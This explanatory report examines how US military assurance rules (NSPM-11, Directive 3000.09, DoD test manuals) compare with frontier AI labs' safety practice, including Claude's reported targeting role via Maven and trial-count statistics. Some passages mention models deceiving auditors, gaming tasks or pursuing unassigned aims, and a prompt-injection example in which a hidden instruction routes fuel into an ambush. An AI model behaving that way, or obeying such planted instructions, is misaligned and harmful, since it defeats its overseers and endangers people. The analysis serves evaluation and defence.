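# Would military assurance requirements strengthen or distort frontier AI safety practice?

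## What is military assurance, and what do AI labs mean by safety?

Military assurance means gathering enough evidence about a system before a crisis to justify depending on it during one. The US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) has rules, offices and test ranges for this purpose, most of them designed for aircraft, ships, missiles and radios. Since 2025 it has signed contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their products on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

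The companies that build these models, usually called labs, check them in their own ways and call this safety work. It is much newer than military assurance and began with different worries, such as a model helping a stranger make a weapon or misleading the people who trained it. Some observers expect a demanding military customer to make the labs more rigorous, while others expect it to shift their effort toward capability, speed and obedience. They disagree partly because the military and the labs use the word "safe" differently.

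### How the military decides whether to trust a system

Assurance means confidence, justified by evidence, that a system will do what its users require and will not do what they forbid. Mission assurance is broader and requires that everything a mission depends on work and stay available, including under attack. This covers fuel depots, satellite links and, if a supplier can switch its product off, the supplier's continued willingness to provide it. An officer who thinks this way may see a model that declines a request during an operation as much like a failed radio.

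Most of the evidence comes from test and evaluation, the formal process of trying out a system and judging the results. Officials often add verification, which checks that the system meets its specification, and validation, which checks that it suits its intended use. Together these are usually called TEVV.

Developmental testing helps engineers build the system. The Department of Defense's guidebook for this stage, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), calls for early reports on unexpected behavior and on whether users trust the system as much as it deserves, because late discoveries mean costly rework. Congress defined operational testing by statute (published on govinfo) as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" of whether equipment is effective and suitable for "typical military users".

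Suppose the Army wants a language model to draft supply plans for a brigade. Developmental testers would measure how often it invents stock numbers. Operational testers would give it to ordinary supply sergeants, cut the network, let a mock enemy feed it false reports, and see whether the fuel arrives. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) treats operational effectiveness as a property of the unit equipped with the system, so a capable model that confuses the sergeants fails. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, similarly argues that technical measures of an AI component may not track how well the system performs in operations.

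Several groups of officials share the work:

- The program office runs the purchase. Under the instruction it must leave enough money and time to correct what testers find, and it must set the conditions (a change of mission, say) that trigger a fresh evaluation later.
- Each service has an operational test agency that reports directly to the service's chief. AcqNotes' *Department of Defense Test Organizations* describes the Army's ATEC, the Navy's OPTEVFOR and the Air Force's AFOTEC.
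- The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, or DOT&E, judges the tests of major programs and others the office selects. No operational test of those programs may start until DOT&E approves the plan, and the office reports independently to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress.
- The Chief Digital and AI Office writes guidance and methods for testing AI, and works with the testers on common tools.

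The military deliberately separates builders from testers. Around 1970, reviewers concluded that the commands that developed and used weapons had become less impartial about them, and a presidential panel recommended that each service create a test organization independent of both. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) applies the same principle to AI test data. Developers and testers share one test set so that they score a model consistently, while testers withhold another, which has no items in common with the training data and includes examples unlike it. The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples such as pictures of vehicles. It excludes generative AI, the kind the labs sell, until test procedures for it mature.

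Safety is a modest part of military assurance. The department counts it as one of fifteen considerations that make a system operationally suitable, alongside transportability, manpower and documentation. In the AI manual, system safety means minimizing accidents, mistakes or misuse that could cause unnecessary harm to "users, equipment, or other systems", unlike at an AI lab, whose list of what to protect would start with the public.

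### What the labs check

A lab first trains a model to predict text, which makes it fluent but does not make it behave consistently. In alignment training, people and, increasingly, other models rate its answers, and the lab adjusts it to give more answers like the ones rated highly. The goal is a model that pursues the aims its developers and users intend, even when nobody is watching or testing it. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude partly on a document it calls a constitution, which describes the values and priorities the company wants Claude to have.

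A refusal occurs when a model declines a request, usually because this training taught it to decline requests of that kind. In its Model Spec, a public document describing how its models should behave, OpenAI asks them to withhold detailed instructions for making chemical or biological weapons. A refusal differs from a usage policy, which sets out what a company's customers may not do. A customer can quickly negotiate a new contract, but a trained refusal stays in the model until the lab changes the model or supplies another one.

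Unlike on an ordinary test, a high score on a dangerous-capability evaluation is bad news. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tests whether a model could give serious help with cyberattacks and other harms, and compares the results with thresholds it calls High and Critical. If a model could break into a defended network, a military tester might record a success, but an OpenAI evaluator has to ask what safeguards the company needs before it releases the model.

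Labs publish much of this in system cards, long reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's cards for Claude cover dangerous capabilities and alignment, including whether the model deceives, games its tasks, or recognises when it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Companies also write frontier safety frameworks, which apply across models and set out in advance which capabilities would worry the company and what it intends to do when a model comes near them. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, for instance, names "critical capability levels" and links them to security and deployment measures.

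The weak point is that labs do most of the checking themselves. A lab trains the model, designs most of the tests, scores them and writes the card. Outside evaluators such as the UK's AI Security Institute examine some models, largely by agreement with the lab. Congress has prohibited a very similar arrangement for major weapons programs. Under the U.S. Code, a contractor's employees may not take part in the operational test of their own product, except to the extent that the Secretary of Defense plans for them to help operate, maintain or support it in combat. If the labs can learn one thing from military practice, it is most likely to keep developers from testing their own products.

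### The four properties in NSPM-11

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), on AI in the national security agencies. Assurance is one of its four pillars, along with adoption, adaptation and accountability. The memorandum requires agencies to adopt only AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and to ensure that no supplier can disable or materially change a system in use without the government's approval. It also gives defense and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) for review, and calls for a plan that would include an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

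Reliability is "the ability of a system to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". A robust system maintains "a level of performance under a variety of circumstances", even "outside intended operating conditions". Steerability is the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system to pursue a given set ...". Controllability is the ability to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system and take corrective action ...".

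| Property in NSPM-11 | Lab practice it most resembles |
|---|---|
| Reliability | Accuracy tests, including counts of invented facts |
| Robustness | Red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to make it fail |
| Steerability | Alignment training |
| Controllability | Monitoring a model in use, and restricting or withdrawing it |
| *None of the four* | Refusing harmful requests; dangerous-capability evaluations; tests for deception and evaluation awareness |

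Steerability comes closest to alignment, but the White House did not specify the objectives. A model is steerable if its operator can direct it toward a given goal, whatever the goal is and whoever gives it. Labs also want models to follow directions, but within some limits that hold even when a user pushes against them. NSPM-11 does contain limits, including one on unlawful surveillance, but the White House placed them in law and policy and made commanders and agency heads accountable for them, without requiring the model itself to object.

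Controllability addresses some of alignment researchers' concerns, since a person who can monitor and correct a model can guard against bad behavior, but only if they can see what the model is really doing. The White House's definition of incident response has a similar gap. It covers degraded performance and lost or spilled data, including from malfunctions and attacks. Read literally, "degraded performance" does not include a model working flawlessly toward an aim nobody gave it.

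Military thinking goes beyond these four one-line definitions. Testers could read "outside intended operating conditions" to include moments when a model's inputs suggest that nobody is monitoring it. The Department of Defense's older principle that AI should be "governable" also covers the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to shut down a system that misbehaves. The military's terms can therefore cover the labs' concerns, but nobody is required to use them that way.

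### The case for each side

Optimists start from the fact that contracts can compel labs to do things that voluntary frameworks cannot. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the first chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, makes this case in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a pair of essays by him and Horowitz. He notes that labs voluntarily submitted frontier models to a civilian standards body for testing under the Biden administration, whereas NSPM-11 brings testing inside the national security agencies and writes assurance into the terms of purchase. He reads the memo as requiring both speed and safeguards, and expects purchases by governments and other large organizations over the next three years to determine which companies operate at scale. *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, published in The Cipher Brief by a former chief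 AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, makes a similar argument. It calls for the military and the labs to build tests together, approve models for specific uses with statistics to support each approval, and hold them to the standard of Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons. The author sees no conflict between safety and performance, arguing that the most accurate and reliable model is also the one that best protects its user.

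Pessimists think the military is adopting AI too hastily. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes NSPM-11 as shifting the priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption, and the White House did tell agencies to make frontier models broadly available "without delay". Senator Elizabeth Warren has demanded hearings on whether the rush exposes Americans to harm, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), finds only "lip service" to constitutional rights. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, is less critical of the memorandum and sees more continuity with Biden's policy than change, but he doubts that this administration will carry out the parts about responsibility. The Federation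 of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* says that testing is part of the Pentagon's culture, but that the Pentagon lacks standardized, enforceable safety benchmarks for AI, especially for open-ended uses. If a buyer wants speed and has no firm measure of safety, labs have good reason to compete on what the buyer can measure and on how few objections they raise.

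Much of this argument combines three questions that can have different answers. The first is whether the military requires rigor in practice. Its written rules do, for the systems they cover, but officials who want a product quickly may narrow the rules, waive them or never apply them. The second is whether the military's requirements amount to safety as the labs use the word. A department could enforce every test to the letter and still end up with a model that plans supply routes very well and deceives its auditors. The third is whether the requirements change what labs do for everyone. A company might build a separate government version, test that version to military standards, and leave its public model unchanged.

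Military requirements would strengthen safety practice broadly only if the answer to all three questions is yes. Distortion requires less, because a demand for speed, or for a model that never refuses, could do damage even if it weren't rigorous, as long as it affected the training and testing that all of a lab's models share.

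## What does the Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive require, and does it cover language models?

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets the rules for weapons that can find or attack targets with little human help. The department first issued it in 2012, and Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, calls the January 2023 version the first major update. Every weapon the directive covers must pass realistic tests, and most weapons that choose their own targets also need approval from some of the Pentagon's most senior officials. The directive doesn't cover software that isn't part of a weapon system, so it probably doesn't apply to most military uses of language models.

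People often misread the directive. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that some news reports have wrongly claimed that US policy prohibits lethal autonomous weapons. The policy also doesn't require a "human in the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 update, notes that the phrase never appears in department policy, and the updated text doesn't use it either. Yet in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (June 2026), a department official cites the directive to support the claim that autonomous capabilities have always had a person in the loop.

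### Who selects the target

The department classifies weapons by who selects the target, regardless of how sophisticated the software is. An autonomous weapon system is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous one is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. If a pilot picks out one ship and fires a missile at it, the missile is semi-autonomous even if it steers itself the whole way. A drone that circles over a valley and attacks anything resembling a radar truck is autonomous. If a supervisor can watch the drone and call off the attack, the department calls it operator-supervised but still counts it as autonomous.

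The directive defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system", so a language model can't be the operator whose choice of target makes a weapon semi-autonomous.

Weapons of both kinds must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department has deliberately left "appropriate" open. According to a 2018 government paper cited by the Congressional Research Service, the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare, and even functions of one weapon. People must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, with care and within the law of war, but they don't have to steer it by hand. For the radar-hunting drone, a commander might choose the valley and the hour after checking that no civilian vehicles there look like radar trucks.

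Human Rights Watch (2023) called the new directive "an inadequate response" to the ethical, legal and security concerns about such weapons. There is a practical case for the directive's loose wording, since a ship under missile attack has seconds to respond, while a planner choosing a target building in a city may have days. But testers can't fail a weapon against a standard with no threshold, so someone has to set one for each weapon. For autonomous weapons, that job falls mainly to the senior reviewers.

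### From design to fielding

Suppose the Army wants to buy the radar-hunting drone. The designers must give it controls that trained operators can easily understand, with clear status feedback and procedures for switching its functions on and off. The drone must also complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator. A drone assigned to one valley for thirty minutes, for example, may not chase a truck over the ridge after forty minutes without that input. Testers can check this limit directly by luring the drone to the boundary.

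The hardware and software then go through verification and validation, including repeated cyber tests. Next, developmental and operational testers try the drone in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. They must analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", confirm that any AI in the weapon is robust, and show that engineers can rapidly reprogram it on new data. These tests apply to every route of purchase, including faster kinds of contract, whether or not the independent test office, DOT&E, oversees the program.

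The department wants testers and designers to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It specifies that this does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk by never attacking, so a drone that never engaged a target would not meet the standard.

After the first round of operational tests, testers must check that any modification hasn't degraded critical safety features. If DOT&E so directs, they also examine each new "operating state", meaning a variable or vector that reflects the system's status. The drone might have four states: searching, tracking, attacking and aborting. Its state transition matrix, a table showing which states can lead to which, would then have sixteen entries. If an update lets the drone return from tracking to searching when it loses a truck, one entry changes, and the testers may have to repeat the operational test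 of the whole weapon.

This bookkeeping suits conventional software better than it suits a language model. A model processes text as short pieces called tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible prompts of just 100 tokens, and any of them might change what the model does next. Testers could still list the states of the software around the model, but they couldn't tell from that list how the model behaves within each state.

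Because the drone is autonomous, senior officials must also approve it twice. Before formal development, it needs approval from the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They review the design and the plans, including how the drone accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets. Before fielding, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The reviewers then verify that testers have assessed the drone in realistic conditions, that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behavior, and that lawyers have finished their review. A substantial change to its algorithms, missions, targets, operating environment or expected enemy countermeasures can require both approvals again.

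Four groups of weapons skip the senior review, though not the testing:

- Semi-autonomous weapons. (The Congressional Research Service describes the review as covering these too, but the directive exempts them.)
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target equipment such as incoming missiles.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles, again by targeting equipment.
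- Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as a jammer.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive the senior review in "cases of urgent military need" if one of the reviewing officials requests it. The waiver doesn't cover the testing rules. According to the Congressional Research Service, the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act also requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver issued under the directive.

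The Barrier Removal Board, created in January 2026, may offer another way around the testing rules. It can waive testing requirements that no statute imposes (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*). The directive is a policy rather than a statute, so the board could plausibly waive its testing rules, and it is unclear whether the department would have to report that to Congress in the same way.

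Outsiders know little about how the review works in practice. In 2022 Michael Horowitz, the official then responsible for the policy, confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the full review (FedScoop, *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*). The prospect of review may have discouraged risky proposals, or the exemptions may have covered everything anyone wanted to build. A year later a spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon (DefenseScoop, *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). Congress has since required an annual report, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons the department approves and deploys.

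### One language model, three jobs

If a military headquarters used the same language model to summarise intelligence, rank possible targets for officers to approve, and direct armed drones, the model's legal position would depend on the task.

| Job | Does the directive apply? | Testing and retesting under it | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising intelligence | No | None | None |
| Ranking targets for human approval | Only if the software counts as part of a weapon system | Required if it does | None, while a person selects the targets |
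| Choosing targets and directing armed drones | Yes | Required | Before development and before fielding, unless exempt or waived |

Using a language model to summarise intelligence falls outside the directive, which excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous "systems that are not weapon systems". The department's AI principles, adopted in 2020, still call for "explicit, well-defined uses" and for testing within them, and NSPM-11 requires agencies to adopt reliable and controllable AI. But these are general commitments, and the department's detailed manual for testing AI excludes generative models for now. A summary that omits a barracks' conversion into a clinic could lead to as many deaths as a faulty missile, but the model that wrote it would have undergone far less specific testing than the missile.

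**Ranking targets** is harder to classify. Software that informs or recommends a decision but leaves the act to a person is a decision-support system. The directive's glossary seems to cover target ranking, because it lists "cuing potential targets to operators" and "prioritizing selected targets" among the functions of semi-autonomous weapons. But the list describes what a weapon system may do, and the department takes its definition of "weapon system" from a separate dictionary. If the model sends coordinates straight to a launcher that fires when an officer presses a button, there is a good case for treating the model and launcher as one weapon system. The case is much weaker if the model produces a list at headquarters and a staff officer writes orders from it.

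If the directive covers the ranking software, its owners must test it against an adaptive enemy, design a clear interface, train the operators and test it again when the model changes. It wouldn't need senior review, because a person still selects the targets. If the directive doesn't cover it, the software is in the same position as the summarising tool. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked about "AI-enabled decision support systems" separately from autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

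**Directing armed drones** triggers all the directive's requirements if the model chooses what to attack. For example, if an officer tells the model to stop enemy vehicles crossing a bridge, and the model decides which vehicles qualify and sends the drones, no person has selected a target. The model and drones together are then an autonomous weapon system. They would need senior review even if a supervisor could abort the strike, because this is an attack and the exemptions for supervised weapons cover only defense. If the officer had chosen a specific convoy and left the model to fly the drones and time the strike, the system would be semi-autonomous and would need the tests but not the review.

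A small change in orders can therefore move the same equipment from one category to another. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius drones made by the defense company Anduril. They can reportedly carry out a whole attack by themselves, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to strike. The directive forbids commanders to use an exempt weapon in a non-exempt way without approval, so its effectiveness here depends on their willingness to follow the rule.

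The directive also excludes unarmed drones, as well as cyber capabilities that may be fully autonomous, and both exclusions matter for general-purpose models. A model could break into an enemy's networks without a person choosing the targets and trigger none of these duties. Yet OpenAI, for one, considers serious help with cyberattacks dangerous enough to have its own threshold.

### Claude and Maven in the Iran campaign

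The military has already used a language model near this boundary. In its 2026 campaign against Iran, US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through the Maven Smart System, a Palantir software platform. Kane and Chaudhry, citing a Washington Post report of 4 March 2026, write that it generated and prioritized roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. NOTUS makes the larger claim that Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks, though commanders may never strike a target on a list. Kane and Chaudhry also give a campaign total of 13,000 strikes over 38 days, from Pentagon data that Breaking Defense reported in May, but this total doesn't show how many strikes involved Claude.

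According to these accounts, Claude was ranking targets for people to approve. In a June Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Pentagon official said that the department's AI tools "do not autonomously select or strike targets". If that is true, the directive did not require senior review of Claude's role, even on the broadest reading. Whether it required testing depends on whether Maven was part of a weapon system, which is unclear from the official's statement.

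A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but seven people on duty around the clock could give each target ten minutes. The rate alone therefore doesn't prove that nobody had time to think. To know whether humans really selected the targets, an investigator would need the number of reviewers, the evidence on their screens and the share of recommendations they rejected. Kane and Chaudhry worry about automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, because language models write articulate recommendations with precise coordinates. The directive sets no minimum for time, evidence or independent checking, so an officer who approves everything still counts as the person who selected the target. However, the directive's interface rules are meant to support "informed and appropriate decisions", and testers could examine the problem if those rules applied to Maven.

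The directive could also miss errors in the data. Early in the war, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that outdated data had reportedly labelled a military facility, according to NOTUS. NOTUS doesn't report that Claude proposed the target. Before an autonomous weapon enters service, senior reviewers must verify that somebody is monitoring changes in its "data inputs", but the monitoring rule for all covered weapons mentions only changes in design and operating environment. That rule might not catch stale data in a targeting tool, even if the department classed the tool as part of a semi-autonomous weapon.

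The boundary may soon move. In April the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine but did not publish the new text, which NDTV reports envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". If the action is an attack on a target that no person selected, such a system is already an operator-supervised autonomous weapon under the directive. It would need senior review unless it fell under the defensive or non-lethal exemptions.

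### Is it the right benchmark for frontier models?

The former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency argues in The Cipher Brief that the Pentagon needs no new philosophy of AI governance because the directive already provides one. According to the essay, the directive requires rigorous testing of "any system", from a simple algorithm to a complex neural network. The essay describes the 2024 ban on AI-controlled nuclear launches as the same standard applied to the most extreme case, and concludes that this standard should be the baseline for frontier models in every mission-critical role.

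This is wrong as a description of the current rules. The directive covers weapon systems, and a model that summarises reports or drafts supply plans isn't one, even if a mission depends on it. NOTUS makes the opposite mistake when it reports that the directive doesn't cover the use of AI or specific tests for it, because it sets explicit tests for AI inside weapons. Between these cases, Just Security finds it unclear where the directive would place AI agents that plan and carry out several steps and propose courses of action to commanders. It also suggests that autonomy may increasingly belong to a network of connected systems, which would make rules written for individual weapons harder to apply.

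The argument holds up better as a proposal. Much of the directive would carry over to a model that ranks targets. Testers could feed the model false reports as an adaptive enemy would, repeat the tests after each update, and count the wrong recommendations that officers approve. The limits on time and area would need an equivalent, such as restricting the model to one operation and an approved set of sources. The Cipher Brief essay proposes approving models use by use and leaving critical steps to narrower tools that testers have already checked, both of which would make the task more manageable. Extending the full directive to a chatbot that drafts emails would waste scarce testers' time. The directive is a sensible benchmark for targeting, but the department would have to amend it to cover decision-support systems.

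### The revision ordered in June 2026

NSPM-11, a memorandum signed on 5 June 2026, gave the department an opportunity to do so. It ordered a review and update of the directive within 90 days, or by about 3 September.

Gallego wrote to Hegseth a week later, worried that the rewrite might speed up fielding, shorten testing or weaken human judgment. His arguments were mainly about military interests. He warned that an adversary could manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into killing American troops or an ally's civilians, and that the ally might then close its bases or airspace to US forces. He asked what would prevent friendly fire caused by AI targeting recommendations, and which staff were working to reduce civilian harm. He requested answers by 26 June and had not received a reply when he spoke to NOTUS the week after sending the letter.

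Just Security recommends tighter definitions, especially of the "specific target group" that a semi-autonomous weapon may attack. The department's examples include a particular formation of enemy tanks. If a brigade launches a drone swarm at such a formation and the tanks scatter before it arrives, it's unclear whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one. If it may, the swarm's software would determine which tanks belonged to the group, and the operator's original selection would matter much less. Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version, told NOTUS that he was less concerned about the revision because he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons. He would rather see Congress protect the human role in decisions to use force.

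No published revision had been found by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The official list, the Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, still showed the January 2023 version on 13 August. The department might have changed the directive without publishing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine, but the law requires it to notify the defense committees within 30 days. People outside the government still have only the 2023 text to go by.

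Hegseth created the Pentagon's Project Agincourt on 30 September to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027 and to try out a purchasing process built around rapid testing and fielding, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Vincent (2026) reported on 2 December in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the project's leaders had set deadlines for the next steps.

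According to NOTUS, the Senate's draft defense bill would write some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law. A board that can waive only non-statutory requirements could then not waive those rules. The bill would also forbid the military to plan attacks with AI unless people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". That would apply the directive's central standard to tools like Maven whether or not they count as weapons, but neither the senators nor the department has defined "appropriate".

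## How would the military test a frontier model, and what could the tests show?

With a few hundred well-chosen trials, military testers could show that a frontier model does one defined job correctly at least 99 times in 100, but not that it is equally dependable at everything else users might ask of it. The result also wouldn't automatically apply to the next version, which the lab might release within weeks.

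The Pentagon's most detailed instructions for this kind of testing are in DoD Manual 5000.101, which took effect in December 2024. The Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications* still listed it unchanged in July 2026. The manual excludes generative AI, so testers don't have to follow it for Claude or ChatGPT. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a web page from the office that oversees developmental testing, describes the office's formal policy as "not yet available". Most of the manual's steps would still make sense for a language model, though. It even requires test plans to allow for hallucinations, the invented statements that generative models are known for.

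### Testing a model that plans a brigade's supplies

The Army language model in the earlier example drafts supply plans for a brigade. Under the Department of Defense manual, testers start by setting out what the model and its users should do together, how they will do it, and what might stop them. Their task might be to read the evening's stock reports and produce, by 4 a.m., a plan that keeps six battalions supplied with more than one day's fuel. Obstacles might include late reports, a closed bridge and a broken satellite link.

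Testers also need to agree on what counts as a failure before they see any results. A plan that sends fuel trucks over a bridge too weak to hold them has failed, while one that misspells a village's name has only a minor error. A risk assessment then determines how much testing each part of the job needs, so supplying fuel would get far more trials than supplying stationery.

The manual's rules on data would be hard to meet for a frontier model. Testers are supposed to get access to the training data, the model's architecture and its trained parameters. They use the training data to check that it doesn't include their withheld test items, and to measure how much those items differ from it. A lab may refuse to hand all this over, and even if it agreed, there would be too much training text for anyone to read.

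A practical substitute is to write new scenarios, preferably from classified exercises that never appeared online. The manual's withheld items are already based on existing defense planning scenarios, and the collection is expected to grow over time. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency, did something similar in July 2026 when it launched a platform that grades models in selected areas on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

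Developmental testers then try out the model by itself. The manual mentions several techniques that would suit a supply model:

- In combinatorial testing, they vary several conditions together. Six conditions with three settings each give 729 combinations, but about a dozen well-chosen cases can include every possible pair of settings.
- In fuzz testing, they feed in random or unexpected inputs, such as a stock report with half its columns missing.
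- In differential testing, they give the same reports to two similar models and investigate wherever the plans disagree.

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so testers would also run each case repeatedly. If the brigade will use a compressed version of the model on a server in a truck, they need to test that version, because compression can change a model's answers.

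Next, a mock enemy attacks the system. The manual's list of attacks includes poisoning the data, tricking the model into wrong answers and extracting information from it. In a prompt injection attack on the supply model, an enemy might hide an instruction in a routine maintenance message, telling the model to send all fuel through one crossing, where artillery is waiting. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper by a Navy engineering officer, reports that Congress included prompt injection among the threats that a new department-wide AI security policy must address. The Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), in effect since February, sets procedures for cyber testing during development. Courtney recommends making adversarial security tests part of operational testing as well.

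When the supply sergeants use the model in the operational test, testers measure the sergeants' workload, how often the model does its task correctly, and how often it does something nobody asked for. They also check whether the sergeants can predict what the model will do and whether they notice when it goes wrong.

Users can trust a system too much or too little. Kane and Chaudhry worry about officers who defer to articulate recommendations. The Federation of American Scientists describes the opposite problem in a program run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Expert test pilots could override an AI that flew air combat, and they often did so too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics. A sergeant who rebuilds every plan by hand gains nothing from even an accurate model.

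The Air Force has already tested AI tools with users in this way. ExecutiveGov's *US, Allies Test AI-Enabled Human-Machine Teaming in Coalition Battle Management Sprint* describes American and allied operators trying out AI tools for battle management alongside six industry teams in Las Vegas.

Testers keep monitoring the model after the brigade starts to depend on it. The manual calls for promptly detecting data drift, which happens when conditions in the field stop resembling the test data. If the brigade moved from a desert to the Arctic, its vehicles would burn fuel at different rates. The manual also calls for automatic alerts and a way to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. Returning to an earlier version works only if the lab still supplies it, so the contract would have to require the lab to do so.

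Updates from the lab can also require new tests. According to DOT&E's *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*, programs stay under the office's oversight as long as substantive changes are planned or the threat changes. A frontier model would probably meet that condition throughout its service life.

### The evaluation harness

In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office in Silicon Valley that buys commercial technology, asked companies to build an "evaluation harness", which is software that gives a model tasks, records its answers and scores them, so that testers can run the same test on any company's model. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence joined the request, and the program was called MYSTIC DEPOT. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026), the agencies wanted the harness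 to run on unclassified networks, in classified clouds and on computers with no outside connection, and to test new models automatically as they arrived.

The harness would compare people working alone, the AI working alone, and both working together. Suppose, using invented figures, that the sergeants alone produce workable plans 92% of the time, the model alone 95%, and the two together only 90%, because the sergeants override some good plans and approve some bad ones. If the Army tested only the model, it would buy a system that made the brigade's planning worse. Testers would need about 1,050 trials in each group to have an 80% chance of telling 92% from 95% at the usual 5% significance level.

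The agencies also wanted the harness to simulate failing networks and to attack models automatically with adversarial prompts. Peck, a Defense News correspondent, quotes a requirement that the harness give "no systemic advantage to particular architectures or vendors". The agencies also requested new benchmarks. ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals* reports that the benchmarks had to resist gaming, in which a company tunes its model to the test, and use open models to set a fair baseline.

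The request closed on 24 March, less than two weeks after it opened. There is no known announcement of a winner, although the Defense Innovation Unit may have chosen one privately. The harness was supposed to serve many programs. Without something like it, each program office would have to build its own tests or rely on the lab's.

### What would this add to the labs' own evaluations?

A lab's evaluators mostly ask what a model can do in general, because millions of people will use it for different purposes. Military testers would ask whether one unit can do one job with it. Failure is much easier to define for a single job, such as keeping a battalion supplied with fuel. The testers would also encounter problems that a lab would rarely see, such as a sergeant on his third night without sleep or a network that drops half the reports.

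Military testers would also simulate a different kind of adversary. Labs' red teams often play a user who wants something harmful from the model, while the brigade's enemy would corrupt what the model reads without ever logging in. Labs have reason to study such attacks too, since criminals can plant instructions in web pages and emails. But labs can't easily imitate a jammed radio or a forged order in exactly the right format, and the military has people whose job is to play the enemy.

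Military testing's most valuable addition may be an independent evaluator, which the labs' own evaluations mostly lack. But DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, has lost much of its staff and might never choose to oversee a brigade's supply software. The program office could then end up relying on a demonstration by the vendor.

### How many trials are enough?

Suppose the model produces a workable plan with probability R each time, and one trial doesn't affect another. The chance of n successes in a row is R multiplied by itself n times, or R^n. To claim with confidence C that reliability is at least R, testers need a run of successes so long that a less reliable model would have at most a 1 − C chance of producing it. So they need

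R^n ≤ 1 − C, which means n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

For 99% reliability at 95% confidence, this is ln(0.05) / ln(0.99), or 298.1, so testers need 299 trials without a failure. The table also shows the yearly total if they check twenty mission types and repeat the tests after monthly updates. Monthly updates are plausible because the department wants new models within 30 days of their public release.

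| Reliability to show, at 95% confidence | Trials with no failure | Twenty mission types, monthly, for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 6,960 |
| 95% | 59 | 14,160 |
| 99% | 299 | 71,760 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 718,800 |

The table assumes that the model never fails during the test, but even a good model might. A model that fails once in 1,000 tries, a tenth of the failure rate the 99% standard allows, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 trials. If testers ran 299 trials for each of the twenty mission types, it would have only about a 1 in 400 chance of finishing without a failure.

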